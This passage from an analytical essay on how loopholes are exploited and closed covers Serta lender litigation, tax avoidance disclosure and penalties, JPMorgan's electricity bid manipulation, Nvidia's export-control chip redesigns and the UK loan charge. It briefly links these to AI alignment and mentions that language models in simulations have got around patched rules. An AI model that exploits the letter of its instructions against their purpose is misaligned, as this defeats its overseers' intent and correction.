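The rulings are compatible even though they had opposite results. Both courts began with the words of the exception, which included "open market" in only one of the cases, and there the phrase was enough to protect the minority. Neither court asked, as the Tenth Circuit did in *Liberty Global*, whether a party had used the text to get a benefit its authors never intended. A minority lender's protection can therefore depend on a phrase that few people thought about when they signed.

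Later rulings have not settled how far courts will go to stop a party from exploiting a contract's wording. A New York trial judge has let lenders pursue a good-faith claim over a deal by STG Logistics, despite the argument that *Mitel* ruled such claims out. The lenders must still prove their case. The decision is reported in *NY Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Excluded Lenders' Claims in STG Logistics* (2026) by Selendy Gay, the law firm that represented the losing lenders in *Mitel*.

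Judges have also disagreed about whether swapping one debt for another is a "payment" that lenders must share. *Serta Decision Vindicates Minority Lenders and Market Consensus*, by Aditya Khanna of Octus, compares two rulings. In May 2026, a New Jersey bankruptcy judge held that a swap was not a payment in a dispute over the food company Del Monte, although he left open whether lenders must share the money they later receive on the new debt. In July, the Texas bankruptcy court ruled the other way in Serta's case. It pointed out that the sharing clause listed exceptions for certain swaps, which would have been unnecessary if swaps never counted as payments.

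### What the excluded lenders recovered

The July ruling was the first successful court challenge to a common form of these deals, according to Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026). Carty, Plowman and Waters (2026), in *The Cost of an Improper Uptier*, set out how the judge calculated the damages. The excluded lenders held $895m of the old loans. If the others had shared the new debt, the excluded lenders would have exchanged 38.9% of their loans for $348m of it. They would have kept the rest, which was worth about $137m at the market price of 25 cents on the dollar. Instead they kept all their old loans, worth about $224m. In millions of dollars, the damages were

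348 + 137 − 224 = 261

The defendants' expert put the loss at $46.1m at most. She argued that a struggling company's debt was worth less than its face value, and that the old loans had traded at only 42 cents on the dollar before the announcement. This is a reasonable point about economic harm, but the agreement required a lender that received too much to buy into the others' loans "for Cash at face value". The judge applied those words, and the lenders who had relied on the literal wording of another clause lost heavily.

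The judge later reduced the total to $161.5m, mainly because some lenders had settled or left the case. That sum includes $56.9m of interest at New York's rate of 9% a year, which charges the defendants for six years' use of the money. Carty and colleagues expected an appeal.

The delay would have mattered more if the excluded lenders could have claimed only from Serta. Its bankruptcy wiped out the claims against the company, and the Fifth Circuit struck out its promise to cover the winning lenders' losses. The excluded lenders could still recover because the money had gone to identifiable investment funds over which the court still had power. Their loss was also financial, so a judge could calculate it years later.

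### How fast the blocking clauses spread

The loan market changed its contracts much faster than the courts ruled on them. The "Serta blocker" makes a loan's repayment priority a "sacred right", so that a majority of lenders cannot demote the minority's loans in an uptier. Buccola and Nini read 664 American loan agreements signed between January 2016 and June 2022. Before the Serta deal, about 40% would have blocked an uptier, mostly by accident, because they kept an older ban on selective buybacks. The share rose to about 75% within a year and over 85% by mid-2022. After controlling for loan size, industry and other factors, Buccola and Nini estimate the increase at 37 percentage points.

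J.Crew blockers took longer to spread. Among loans that allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, the share with these blockers was only about six percentage points higher in the three and a half years after J.Crew's deal, then about 50 points higher after mid-2020. Buccola and Nini think J.Crew's deal did not worry lenders enough, and that lenders changed their minds when five companies moved intellectual property in the same way between April and July 2020. They cannot rule out that the market was slow to react, but they find this less convincing because it reacted to Serta within a year. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that lawyers who were already adding Serta blockers to their forms added J.Crew blockers too.

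CreditSights' *Software new-issue BSL covenant terms* (2026) gives yearly figures from the research firm Covenant Review. These are the shares of new loans outside the software industry that included each clause:

| Year | Serta blocker | J.Crew blocker |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% | 5% |
| 2021 | 39% | 35% |
| 2022 | 48% | 55% |
| 2023 | 56% | 60% |
| 2024 | 59% | 67% |
| 2025 | 65% | 72% |

The Serta figures are lower than Buccola and Nini's partly because they include only the named clause, while Buccola and Nini count any wording that stops an uptier. The samples also differ. In its own sample, Octus found Serta blockers in 74% of American agreements in the first half of 2026, according to Khanna. In Europe, every leveraged buyout and full refinancing that Octus reviewed in the same period had both blockers (Conway, *H1'26 European Leveraged Loans Wrap*, 2026).

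No legislature took part in this. Lenders knew who had harmed them, had enough money at stake to sue, and could demand different wording in the next loan, but tax authorities often have to discover a scheme before they can challenge it. Lenders can also protect themselves without a court. Three months after the Serta deal closed, several of the excluded funds agreed to negotiate as a group so that the company could not make separate deals with them.

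A contractual patch normally covers only new agreements. *Lens on Loopholes Q1'26 Update* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, almost six years after the Serta deal, 34.2% of the loans in a leading index still let a majority of lenders demote the rest, and 31.0% still let borrowers move intellectual property as J.Crew had. Both shares were just under 30% among loans trading below 90 cents on the dollar, where the temptation to use a loophole is greatest.

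Bargaining power matters as well as knowledge. Miller found the Serta loophole in 90.3% of loans to companies owned by Blackstone, but in 13.3% of loans to companies owned by Platinum Equity, another private equity firm. Some borrowers agree to a blocker and then negotiate exceptions to it. In the first half of 2026, 39% of the agreements in Octus's sample allowed "privately negotiated" purchases, the route that *Mitel* opened, up from 35% in 2025. Octus's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* warns that some investors now treat the clause as a formality.

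A few lenders have tried broader terms. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) found two deals with catch-all blockers, which cover such transactions in general rather than one known technique. These blockers work like an anti-abuse doctrine written into the contract, and they give judges the explicit instruction that was missing in *Mitel*. However, they also reintroduce the vagueness that borrowers pay lawyers to avoid.

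### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the objective people give an AI system as an incomplete contract that lacks the support of courts and social norms. They treat AI alignment, the task of getting a system to do what people actually want, as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot spell out in advance everything the job requires. They propose research on AI systems that could reproduce how people relate a contract to the rules and norms around it.

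The loan cases complicate this proposal because courts vary a great deal in what they will add to a contract's wording. The worker in the proposal's vase example can count on an implied duty of care, but when the minority lenders in *Mitel* asked for an implied promise of equal treatment, the court refused. An AI system that had learned to predict New York judgments perfectly would have advised Mitel to go ahead. Learning how courts fill gaps would therefore not be enough to make an agent respect the purpose of its instructions, at least where courts leave sophisticated parties to protect themselves.

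After the fact, lenders could also replace their old agreements, and the excluded Serta lenders could claim money for the harm already done. Changing the wording carries over easily to AI agents, because a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions far more quickly than the loan market replaced its agreements. Claiming money is harder to carry over, because an agent has no money of its own to pay a claim.

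## How do regulators detect exploitation and make it unprofitable?

Regulators detect exploits by making promoters and users report them, by auditing, and by collecting tips from insiders. They then have to prove the case, take back the gains, and add a fine to deter others. Detection can be slow because a tax authority may not know for years that it has lost money, unlike the lenders that Serta excluded.

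### Duties to report a scheme

The UK introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) in 2004. Under the rules in HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, a promoter must report a scheme if it could give someone a tax advantage, that advantage is one of its main benefits, and the scheme fits at least one "hallmark". A hallmark is a feature that regulations associate with avoidance, such as secrecy about how the scheme works or an unusually high fee. The duty to report applies whether or not the scheme would succeed in court.

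The promoter normally has five days to report a scheme after it starts marketing it. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter gives to its clients to enter on their tax returns. Promoters also send HMRC lists of these clients. Clients must report the scheme themselves if a foreign promoter doesn't, or if the promoter is a lawyer and legal privilege prevents disclosure. A company that designs a scheme for its own use must report it within 30 days of carrying it out. Reporting does not change anyone's tax bill, but it helps HMRC identify which returns to question and gives Parliament an early chance to amend the law.

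American rules make both the taxpayer and the adviser report. IRS's *Abusive tax shelters and transactions* describes five kinds of reportable transaction:

- "listed" transactions, which the IRS has already identified as tax avoidance
- "transactions of interest", which it suspects but does not yet know enough about to list
- deals that an adviser sells under a promise of confidentiality, for at least a minimum fee
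- deals in which the adviser refunds the fee if the tax benefit fails
- certain losses

GAO's *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the double duty lets the IRS trace one taxpayer to the adviser, and the adviser to all the other clients. An adviser who does not hand over a client list within 20 business days of a request faces a penalty of $10,000 for each further day. A taxpayer who fails to report generally owes a penalty of 75% of the tax the transaction saved, according to Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?*, but the statute caps this at $200,000, a small sum for a large company.

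The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) now takes longer to flag new schemes. It used to list a transaction by publishing a notice, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the Tax Court have both held that it must consult the public first. The Treasury's regulation in *Liberty Global* failed for lack of such consultation. In 2017, for example, the IRS listed a scheme that used inflated land valuations to claim charitable deductions, but in December 2022 it had to start again by proposing the same listing as a regulation.

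### What the number of disclosures shows

HMRC issued 607 scheme numbers in 2005–06, the busiest year, but only 9 in 2014–15 and 16 in 2018–19, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* (2020). In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance*, the government cites a fall of over 95% as evidence that the avoidance market has shrunk.

Since 2014, HMRC has been able to demand disputed tax from users of a disclosed scheme before the dispute is settled, so if a promoter reports a scheme, its clients may have to pay immediately. According to HMRC, promoters then stopped reporting one of the most common types, disguised remuneration, which pays people in loans that they will probably never repay, but the number of people using these schemes stayed about the same. Of roughly 250 such schemes that HMRC later pursued, fewer than half had the reference number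 that HMRC gives to disclosed schemes.

Some of the decline in disclosures reflects a real decline in avoidance. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) reports that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly given up avoidance schemes, leaving 20 to 30 active promoters, some of them offshore. But the remaining promoters are the least likely to report their schemes, so the number of disclosures is now a poor measure of how much avoidance remains. Since 2021 HMRC has been able to register unreported schemes itself, and it had done so 48 times by the end of 2024.

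The IRS has had the opposite problem. According to GAO, taxpayers sent it 90,167 disclosures in 2009, but about 98% concerned losses, most of which the IRS did not regard as avoidance. Only 1,293 involved listed transactions. The total had risen sharply since 2008 because more taxpayers lost money in the recession.

Harsher penalties for failing to report could push the UK in the same direction. When the government proposed making it a crime not to report a scheme, some advisers replied that the hallmarks were too "fuzzy" and that firms would report schemes just to protect themselves, according to HMRC's summary of the responses. The government left the offence out of the measures in HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025). Instead, since 18 March 2026, HMRC has no longer had to ask a tribunal before fining promoters for failing to report, according to Bloomberg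 Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026).

### Audits, tips and rewards

Regulators also look for schemes that nobody has reported. HMRC searches payroll data for people who may have joined one, and writes to them within two months. Nearly 2,500 taxpayers have reported a scheme or promoter to HMRC since it launched a publicity campaign in 2020. The IRS runs a hotline that accepts anonymous tips. American law also entitles some whistleblowers to between 15% and 30% of what the IRS collects with their help, if more than $2m is in dispute. A reward this large gives every accountant and assistant who knows about a scheme a reason to report it, and insiders can often supply emails that show the scheme's purpose.

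An audit can identify a great deal of unpaid tax, but the government may not collect all of it. Between 2006 and 2010, the IRS's large-business division examined 9,400 returns with suspected tax schemes and recommended $42.4bn in extra tax, a total that included every other problem on those returns. Taxpayers disputed about 84% of it. The IRS did not track how much it eventually collected, so the share recovered is unknown. Another division closed 1,466 investigations of scheme promoters in the same period, and 38% of them led to a penalty or a court order to stop.

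### Proof and recovery

A regulator that finds a scheme must still prove its case, even on the preliminary question of whether the promoter should have reported it. HMRC decided that Property118, which sold a tax scheme to landlords, should have disclosed the scheme. In August 2026, the think tank Tax Policy Associates reported that a tribunal had ruled in the firm's favour. The think tank considers the ruling vulnerable to appeal, and points out that it does not help the firm's clients, whose tax bills depend on whether the scheme works.

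HMRC can reduce the harm from such delays by demanding disputed tax before the case is decided. People who must pay first have no reason to prolong the case, and there is no risk that they will have spent the money by the time HMRC wins.

### When does a penalty deter?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in 1968. He treated an offender as someone who compares the expected gain from breaking a rule with the expected cost. Suppose an exploit brings a gain G, and the exploiter has a probability p of having to repay it with a fine F on top. The expected profit is

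G − p(G + F)

so the exploit does not pay when p(G + F) is greater than G. The fine must therefore exceed G × (1 − p) / p.

If p is 0.2, the fine must be more than four times the gain. Someone who tries a £1m exploit five times would expect to keep £4m and to be caught once, so a fine of £4m would only cancel out the profit. By comparison, the 40% penalty for transactions without economic substance is a tenth of that size relative to the tax saved. The required fine rises quickly as the probability falls:

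| Probability of having to pay | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |

The probability that an exploiter pays a penalty depends on detection, proof and collection. A regulator that detects half of all exploits, proves its case in 80% of those, and collects the money in half of the cases it proves will penalise only 20% of exploits. Becker pointed out that raising fines costs less than catching more offenders. This seems to favour rare but enormous fines, which work only if offenders can pay them.

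Many promoters cannot pay their penalties, or have arranged their finances so that they cannot. Hyrax Resourcing ran a disguised remuneration scheme with over 1,000 users and did not report it. HMRC applied for a penalty in February 2020, and the First-tier Tribunal imposed one of £1m in July 2022, in *HMRC v Hyrax Resourcing Limited* (2022). TaxWatch's *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) reports that Hyrax's accounts showed no current assets and that HMRC is unlikely to collect anything. HMRC estimates that the scheme earned nearly £38m in fees, which probably went to another company.

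Even full payment of the penalty would have taken less than 3% of those fees. Becker's condition assumes that the offender returns the gain and also pays the fine, but this penalty did not recover the fees. The scheme would have been profitable even if its promoters had been certain that HMRC would catch them. TaxWatch describes a similar case in which a tribunal set a penalty of £900,000 for a company with net assets of £16,000. In a third case, *HMRC v Tailored UK Services Limited* (First-tier Tribunal, 2026), HMRC applied in August 2023 and the tribunal decided in March 2026, when the company was already in liquidation.

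HMRC often cannot recover the money from such companies, so it has sought powers to stop them earning it. Its 2025 measures include a ban on promoting schemes with no realistic prospect of success, and notices ordering banks, insurers and social media companies to stop serving promoters who break such a ban.

A penalty also fails to deter people who do not weigh it. Some users of disguised remuneration schemes are agency workers who did not know that the company handling their pay had put them in one. An employee may care more about this year's bonus than about a fine the employer might pay in three years. A similar problem could arise where an AI agent acts and its deployer pays the fine.

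### JPMorgan's electricity bids

JPMorgan could pay a penalty, and the market operator saw every bid it made. When the bank took over Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas-fired power plants in Southern California, for which it paid $170m a year in rent. The plants usually cost more to run than their electricity was worth. In January 2010 the bank also took on two units at Huntington Beach, partly to gain experience of the market, and ran them at a loss for eight months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates American wholesale electricity markets. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes what the bank did next.

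California ISO, a non-profit, runs the state's grid and wholesale electricity market. Its software chooses among power plants' bids for the following day, and the chosen plants normally receive the market price. If that price does not cover a chosen plant's bid, California ISO adds a "make-whole payment". This protects plants that bid in good faith and that the grid needs. However, the payment depended on the plant's bid instead of its actual costs, and the market's official rulebook, the tariff, let a plant bid up to twice its estimated costs for its minimum output.

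In September 2010 JPMorgan began to bid in a way that took advantage of these rules.

1. It priced the first 91 megawatts, the least that a unit could reliably produce, at about $90 per megawatt-hour. This was the highest price allowed. Market prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. It priced the rest of the unit's output, up to about 225 megawatts, at minus $30, the lowest price allowed. In effect it offered to pay the operator to take the electricity. The average price of the unit's full output was now about $19, so the software often accepted the bid.
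3. On the day itself, it offered to buy back the extra output at slightly more than the market price it expected. The software often agreed, and the unit ran at its minimum.
4. Because the unit had not produced the extra electricity, the formula for make-whole payments largely ignored the negative bids. JPMorgan collected the full $90 for the minimum output, as well as market revenue for the same electricity.

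On 22 September 2010, for example, one unit earned about $72,000 in the market and cost $107,000 to run. A make-whole payment of $160,000 turned this loss into a $125,000 profit. Over six months the two units made $27m before rent, all of it from make-whole payments. In October the traders sent executives an optimistic projection of $1.5bn to $2bn in profits by 2018 if the bids kept working across all the plants.

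### How the operator responded

California ISO noticed the bids in January 2011, about four months after they began, according to its *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). On 25 March it asked FERC to approve a tariff change that would block the bids. FERC approved the change in May but applied it from an earlier date, so that JPMorgan could not continue while the request was pending.

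By early April JPMorgan was using a different method. It offered electricity at minus $30 for the last hours of one day, and the next morning asked $999 for the hours between midnight and 2 a.m. The software planned only one day at a time, so it had already scheduled the plants to run late in the evening. The plants could not shut down instantly, so the operator had to pay $999 for electricity with a market price of about $12 while they wound down. JPMorgan received about $26m in make-whole payments in eleven weeks.

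It tried similar methods with a plant in Michigan, where another operator, MISO, ran the market. In one case it changed the plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20 after MISO had accepted a bid. The change would have earned it about $2.5m for $123,000 worth of gas if a MISO employee had not intervened manually.

FERC counted twelve strategies, and JPMorgan began ten of them while an investigation was under way. The two operators had to amend their tariffs five times in 2011 and 2012. Each amendment was quick by legal standards, but it blocked only the strategy that JPMorgan had already used.

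A broader rule saved more money. When California ISO needed a particular plant to keep the grid reliable, the rule let it pay the market rate instead of the plant's bid. California ISO estimates that this avoided $227m in excess costs in 2012, almost all from JPMorgan's plants. This was nearly twice what the settlement later returned to California, and the operator did not have to recover any of it.

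### The $410m settlement

JPMorgan settled on 30 July 2013 for $410m. It paid a $285m penalty to the US Treasury and gave up $125m in disgorgement (the profits from the alleged wrong, with interest). Of that $125m, $124m went to benefit electricity customers in California and $1m to benefit those in the Midwest. The bank admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

JPMorgan also dropped its challenge to an earlier FERC order about the flawed payment formula. That order, issued in June 2013, allowed California ISO to recalculate past payments and recover $52m from generators, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes. About $35m of this had gone to JPMorgan.

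The penalty was about 2.3 times the disgorgement. By Becker's condition, this would have deterred a company that expected at least a 31% chance of having to pay. FERC sometimes imposes relatively smaller penalties. In 2021 another company, Alliance NYGT, paid a penalty of $420,000 and disgorgement of about $464,000, according to FERC's list of enforcement cases. By the same condition, this would deter only a company that expected more than a 52% chance of having to pay.

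JPMorgan's chance of being caught was surely higher than either figure, since the operator received all the bank's bids and knew what it had paid for them. The bank may have underestimated the risk, or its traders may have seen the tariff as the only rule, believed that bids following it were lawful, and so expected no penalty.

### The anti-manipulation rule and its critics

FERC relied mainly on a general rule against manipulation rather than on the tariff. During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron had, among other schemes, collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving it. Congress responded in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 by giving FERC broad power to prohibit manipulation, and FERC adopted the rule the following year. It forbids anyone to use a fraudulent scheme, or a course of business that operates as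 a fraud, in connection with buying or selling electricity under FERC's jurisdiction. To violate the rule, a person must also have acted with the required state of mind, called scienter.

Like the economic substance doctrine, the rule is a standard. FERC modelled it on a securities rule and did not list the forbidden practices, because "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". Enron had argued that regulators should have specified the misconduct in advance, but FERC answered in 2004 that this would force them to "continually fight the last war". The five tariff amendments in the JPMorgan case support FERC's answer.

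Critics usually complain that the rule punishes conduct the tariff allowed. JPMorgan's prices for California stayed within the limits, and the tariff required the operator to pay. The bank had not lied about its prices either, so it is not obvious whom it deceived. A company that finds a profitable bid by reading the rulebook carefully could reasonably ask why the operator doesn't just fix the rulebook.

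FERC replied that breaking the tariff and manipulating the market are separate questions, and that conduct can deceive without a false statement. In its view, the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software, and JPMorgan expected them to lose money at market prices. FERC's reasoning resembles the test in section 7701(o), because the bids made no sense apart from the make-whole payments. The scienter requirement also gives companies some protection that the strict American tax penalty lacks, since a company that receives an excessive payment by accident has not committed fraud.

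The evidence of intent against JPMorgan was strong. In an internal presentation in January 2011, the bank praised a new strategy that captured the make-whole payments, but when California ISO asked the traders to explain their bids that spring, they did not mention those payments. FERC also found one plain breach of the Midwest tariff, the false 20-hour running time, which JPMorgan's compliance staff had identified as a violation in October 2010.

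JPMorgan settled, so no court tested the broader theory. If it had refused, it could have required FERC to seek an order from a federal district court, which could examine the law and the facts afresh, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. Barclays had chosen that route in another manipulation case earlier the same month.

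## Do closed loopholes stay closed, and how much exploitation remains?

Closed loopholes often reopen in a slightly different form, because a patch usually blocks only the exploit that prompted it. Over a period of months, JPMorgan's traders responded to each tariff amendment by changing their bids. The same pattern has played out over years with American limits on chip exports and British laws against paying wages as loans. Still, HMRC estimates that tax avoidance costs the UK only about £0.7bn a year, though this figure excludes some of the largest forms of avoidance.

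### Chip export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from helping the Chinese military. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for chips that had both a computing-speed score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

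Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, Nvidia only needed to lower one of the two speeds. It cut the connection speed to 400, left the computing speed alone, and announced the modified chip as the A800 a month later. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100 and called the slower version the H800.

On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection test from the rule, which brought both chips under the licence requirement. It also added a limit on "performance density", the speed score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from getting around the rule by linking many small chips. A chip that scored below 2,400, with a density below 3.2, still needed no licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. It computed much more slowly than an H100, but its memory was faster, which matters a great deal for running a trained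 model.

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not tell Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence until 9 April 2025. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed.

| Restriction | Redesigned chip | Time to redesign | Time until the next restriction |
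|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800, announced November 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
| October 2022 | H800, announced March 2023 | 5 months | 7 months |
| October 2023 | H20, orders from early 2024 | about 4 months | about 14 months |

These response times are short compared with the seven years of *Liberty Global*, partly because export rules are exempt from the public consultation requirement that the Treasury failed to meet in that case. But the recovery share was zero, because the government could not take back chips that Nvidia had already delivered. Nvidia sold $4.6bn of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced. In December 2024, more than a year after the amendment that covered H800s, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

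It is debatable whether Nvidia exploited a loophole. A numerical limit defines what exporters may sell, and a company that designs a product to stay below it is complying with the letter of the rule. The A800 is the clearest case of an exploit because it kept all of the A100's computing speed. The H20 lacks most of the H100's computing speed, so it is harder to argue that it defeated the purpose of a rule about speed.

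The government then changed its mind about the purpose. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license the H20, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose speed score is almost seven times the H20's. A January 2026 rule let officials approve such chips case by case. A related patch lasted even less time. In September 2025 the Commerce Department closed an easy way around its blacklist by extending it to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

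### Wages paid as loans

The British government did try to recover past gains. From around 1999, promoters sold disguised remuneration schemes, in which an employer paid money to a trust, often offshore, and the trust lent it to the worker. The schemes were meant to avoid income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, which apply to earnings but not to loans.

HMRC challenged these schemes in court and mostly lost at first. Judges consistently found that the loans were real loans and therefore not earnings, as TaxationWeb's *Loan charge independent review some meat but no blood* explains. On 9 December 2010 the government announced legislation to tax such payments made through third parties, and Parliament passed it in 2011.

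Promoters redesigned their schemes and found new customers. Hyrax, which a tribunal fined £1m, sold the successor to K2, a scheme that had made headlines in the early 2010s, according to HMRC's *Tax avoidance promoter fined £1 million*. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reports that the number of people using marketed avoidance schemes rose from 22,000 to 30,000 in the five years to 2018–19, as promoters turned to middle-income contractors and agency workers. Some promoters went back to people whose loan schemes had failed and sold them another scheme as the solution. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* estimates that loan schemes and closely related schemes still made up about 99% of the market a decade after the 2011 law.

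The Supreme Court ruled for HMRC in July 2017, in a case about Rangers, a Scottish football club. It held that the money counted as the employees' earnings when the club paid it into the trust, so it no longer mattered whether the later loans were real. Ray McCann, a former president of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, reviewed the episode for the government in 2025. He concluded that the long wait for this ruling had allowed promoters to keep selling the schemes, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025).

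### The loan charge

By 2016 HMRC had missed its deadline for questioning many of the old tax returns. The government therefore announced a new tax, the loan charge, which Parliament enacted in 2017. The charge added up all the scheme loans a person still owed on 5 April 2019 and taxed the total as income of that single year, without reopening the old years. According to *Loan charge review* (Dunton, 2019), the charge covered loans made as long ago as 1999, and the government hoped to collect £3.2bn.

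Adding the loans together could greatly increase the tax bill. Suppose a worker with no other income had borrowed £20,000 a year for five years. At 2018–19 rates, the tax would have been £1,630 a year, or £8,150 in total, if each loan were taxed in its own year. Taxed together as £100,000 of income, the loans cost £28,360, because the worker gets one tax-free allowance instead of five and more than half of the total falls into the 40% band. The government intended this to pressure people to settle before the deadline.

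Amyas Morse, a former head of the National Audit Office, delivered the first of two official reviews in December 2019. The government accepted all but one of his recommendations, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 20th December 2019* (2019). The government limited the charge to loans made on or after 9 December 2010, when in Morse's view the law had become clear, and exempted loans made before April 2016 if the user had properly disclosed the scheme and HMRC had not acted.

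McCann went further in the *Loan Charge Review 2025 Final Report* (McCann, 2025). He calls the charge "the most controversial anti-avoidance measure of our time" and links it to ten suicides. He recommended taxing the loans in the years people received them, dropping late-payment interest, and making an allowance for promoters' fees, which were typically 18% to 20% of the value of a worker's contract. The government agreed in November 2025 and decided to write off another £5,000 for each person. Someone who had earned £30,000 a year, used a scheme for three years and now owed £21,422 would have 89% of that debt cancelled. The Treasury expected to write off the whole debt of about 10,000 people and to give up about £365m by 2030–31.

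The main objection is that the charge was retrospective. The Loan Charge APPG (2020), a group of MPs and peers concerned about the charge, rejected even Morse's compromise. It argued that the law was not clear in 2010, because the 2011 legislation covered only loans from a third party to an employee. Mike Penning, one of the group's chairs, said the charge should apply only from the date it was introduced.

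HMRC answers that the tax was always due. McCann had written in a draft that, barring obvious failures, a tax scheme "works" until a judge decides that it doesn't. Officials objected that a court declares what the law meant all along, so "the scheme never worked". McCann changed the sentence to say that a scheme appears to most people to work until a judge decides otherwise.

The officials are right about what judgments do, and the *Rangers* ruling supports them on the tax, but this doesn't answer the stronger part of the complaint. Time limits exist so that people can eventually rely on an unchallenged return, even if it was wrong, and the charge removed that protection from people HMRC had never challenged. The charge also fell mostly on users rather than on the promoters who had kept the fees.

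The policy partly succeeded in recovering money. Between the 2016 announcement and March 2024, HMRC agreed about 25,000 settlements covering £4.2bn, although these figures include loan schemes outside the charge. About 23,000 individuals and 4,000 employers had still not settled by late 2025. The law can allow money to be recovered long after the people who received it have spent it, and collecting it then does a kind of harm that the loss formula does not include.

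### Narrow and broad patches

Some patches target the specific exploit that prompted them. Examples include the April 2025 requirement, which used the H20's memory speed as its limit, and the J.Crew blockers that lenders wrote into their agreements. Such patches are quick to draft and easy to obey, but the next designer can see from them exactly what to change. In simulations, language models have also gotten around patched rules this way.

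Other patches restate the purpose, as the 2011 law on loan schemes tried to do. It covered arrangements that were "in essence" a means of providing rewards or loans in connection with someone's employment, whatever their form. But this broad test applied only if there was an employee and a third party, and planners could try to avoid those two conditions instead. In 2017 Parliament added rules for the self-employed. The conditions for using a purpose clause limit how much it can cover, and section 7701(o) has the same weakness in the words "where the doctrine is relevant".

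Both approaches make the law more complex. The 2011 law has dozens of sections, many of which protect share plans, pensions and other ordinary benefits that its broad wording would have caught. An American chip exporter had two numbers to check in 2022. By January 2026 it also had to consider density, memory speed, whether the chip was designed or marketed for data centres, and independent testing. Honest businesses bear most of this burden, since they have to read every patch, including those aimed at tricks they would never try.

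Another approach is to make someone who can pay responsible for the tax. Since April 2026, a recruitment agency that hires workers through a separate payroll company has been liable if that company fails to pay the workers' tax. This gives agencies, which usually have assets and a reputation to protect, a reason to avoid payroll companies that run tax schemes, even though the rule does not describe any particular scheme.

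### HMRC's estimate of avoidance

Avoidance could persist through all these rounds and still be small in total. HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025) estimates that avoidance accounted for £0.7bn of the 2023–24 tax gap, the difference between the tax HMRC should receive and the tax it collects. That was about 1% of the gap and the smallest of the eight causes, while carelessness accounted for 31%. Only about £0.2bn of the avoidance came from marketed schemes.

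The total tax gap for 2024–25 was £59.2bn, or 6.4% of all tax due, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). In the 2026 figures, carelessness accounts for 35% of the gap and error for 16%. The criminal categories together account for 26%, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. That leaves about 23%, or £13.6bn, for avoidance, unpaid debts and disagreements about the law combined.

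HMRC also estimates that its compliance work secured £48bn in 2024–25 that people would otherwise not have paid. Without this work, the tax gap would have been about £107bn, so HMRC prevented or recovered roughly 45% of it. This percentage is a rough guide to how well correction works in general, since most of the money has nothing to do with loopholes and HMRC is assessing its own work.

The £0.7bn figure is imprecise. HMRC has rated its estimate for marketed schemes as having "very high" uncertainty, and a change of method in 2025 reduced the share of the tax gap attributed to avoidance. Revisions to the total gap can be much larger than the avoidance figure. HMRC first put the 2023–24 gap at £46.8bn, then raised it to £52.8bn a year later. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) points out that HMRC almost always revises earlier years' figures upwards.

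HMRC's definition of avoidance affects the estimate more than the imprecision does. HMRC counts as avoidance an attempt to gain a tax advantage that Parliament never intended, usually through contrived transactions. It counts genuine disagreements about what the law means separately, as "legal interpretation", which made up 12% of the 2023–24 tax gap, or about £5.6bn. The boundary between the two is a matter of judgment, and reclassifying an eighth of legal interpretation as avoidance would double the avoidance estimate. The tax gap also covers only taxes that HMRC collects, so it excludes avoidance of business rates, such as Westminster's snail farms.

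Income hidden abroad is another weak point, although hiding it is evasion rather than avoidance. According to Tax Justice UK's *Tax Gap 2026* (2026), HMRC has told MPs that it holds indicative figures for the amount at stake offshore but will not publish them. TaxWatch (2025) calculates that international exchanges of bank data have brought in £821m since 2018–19, less than 40% of the tax HMRC thought was due on those accounts. This is one of the few direct measurements of the share recovered, and it is low even though foreign banks had handed over the account details.

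### Profit shifting

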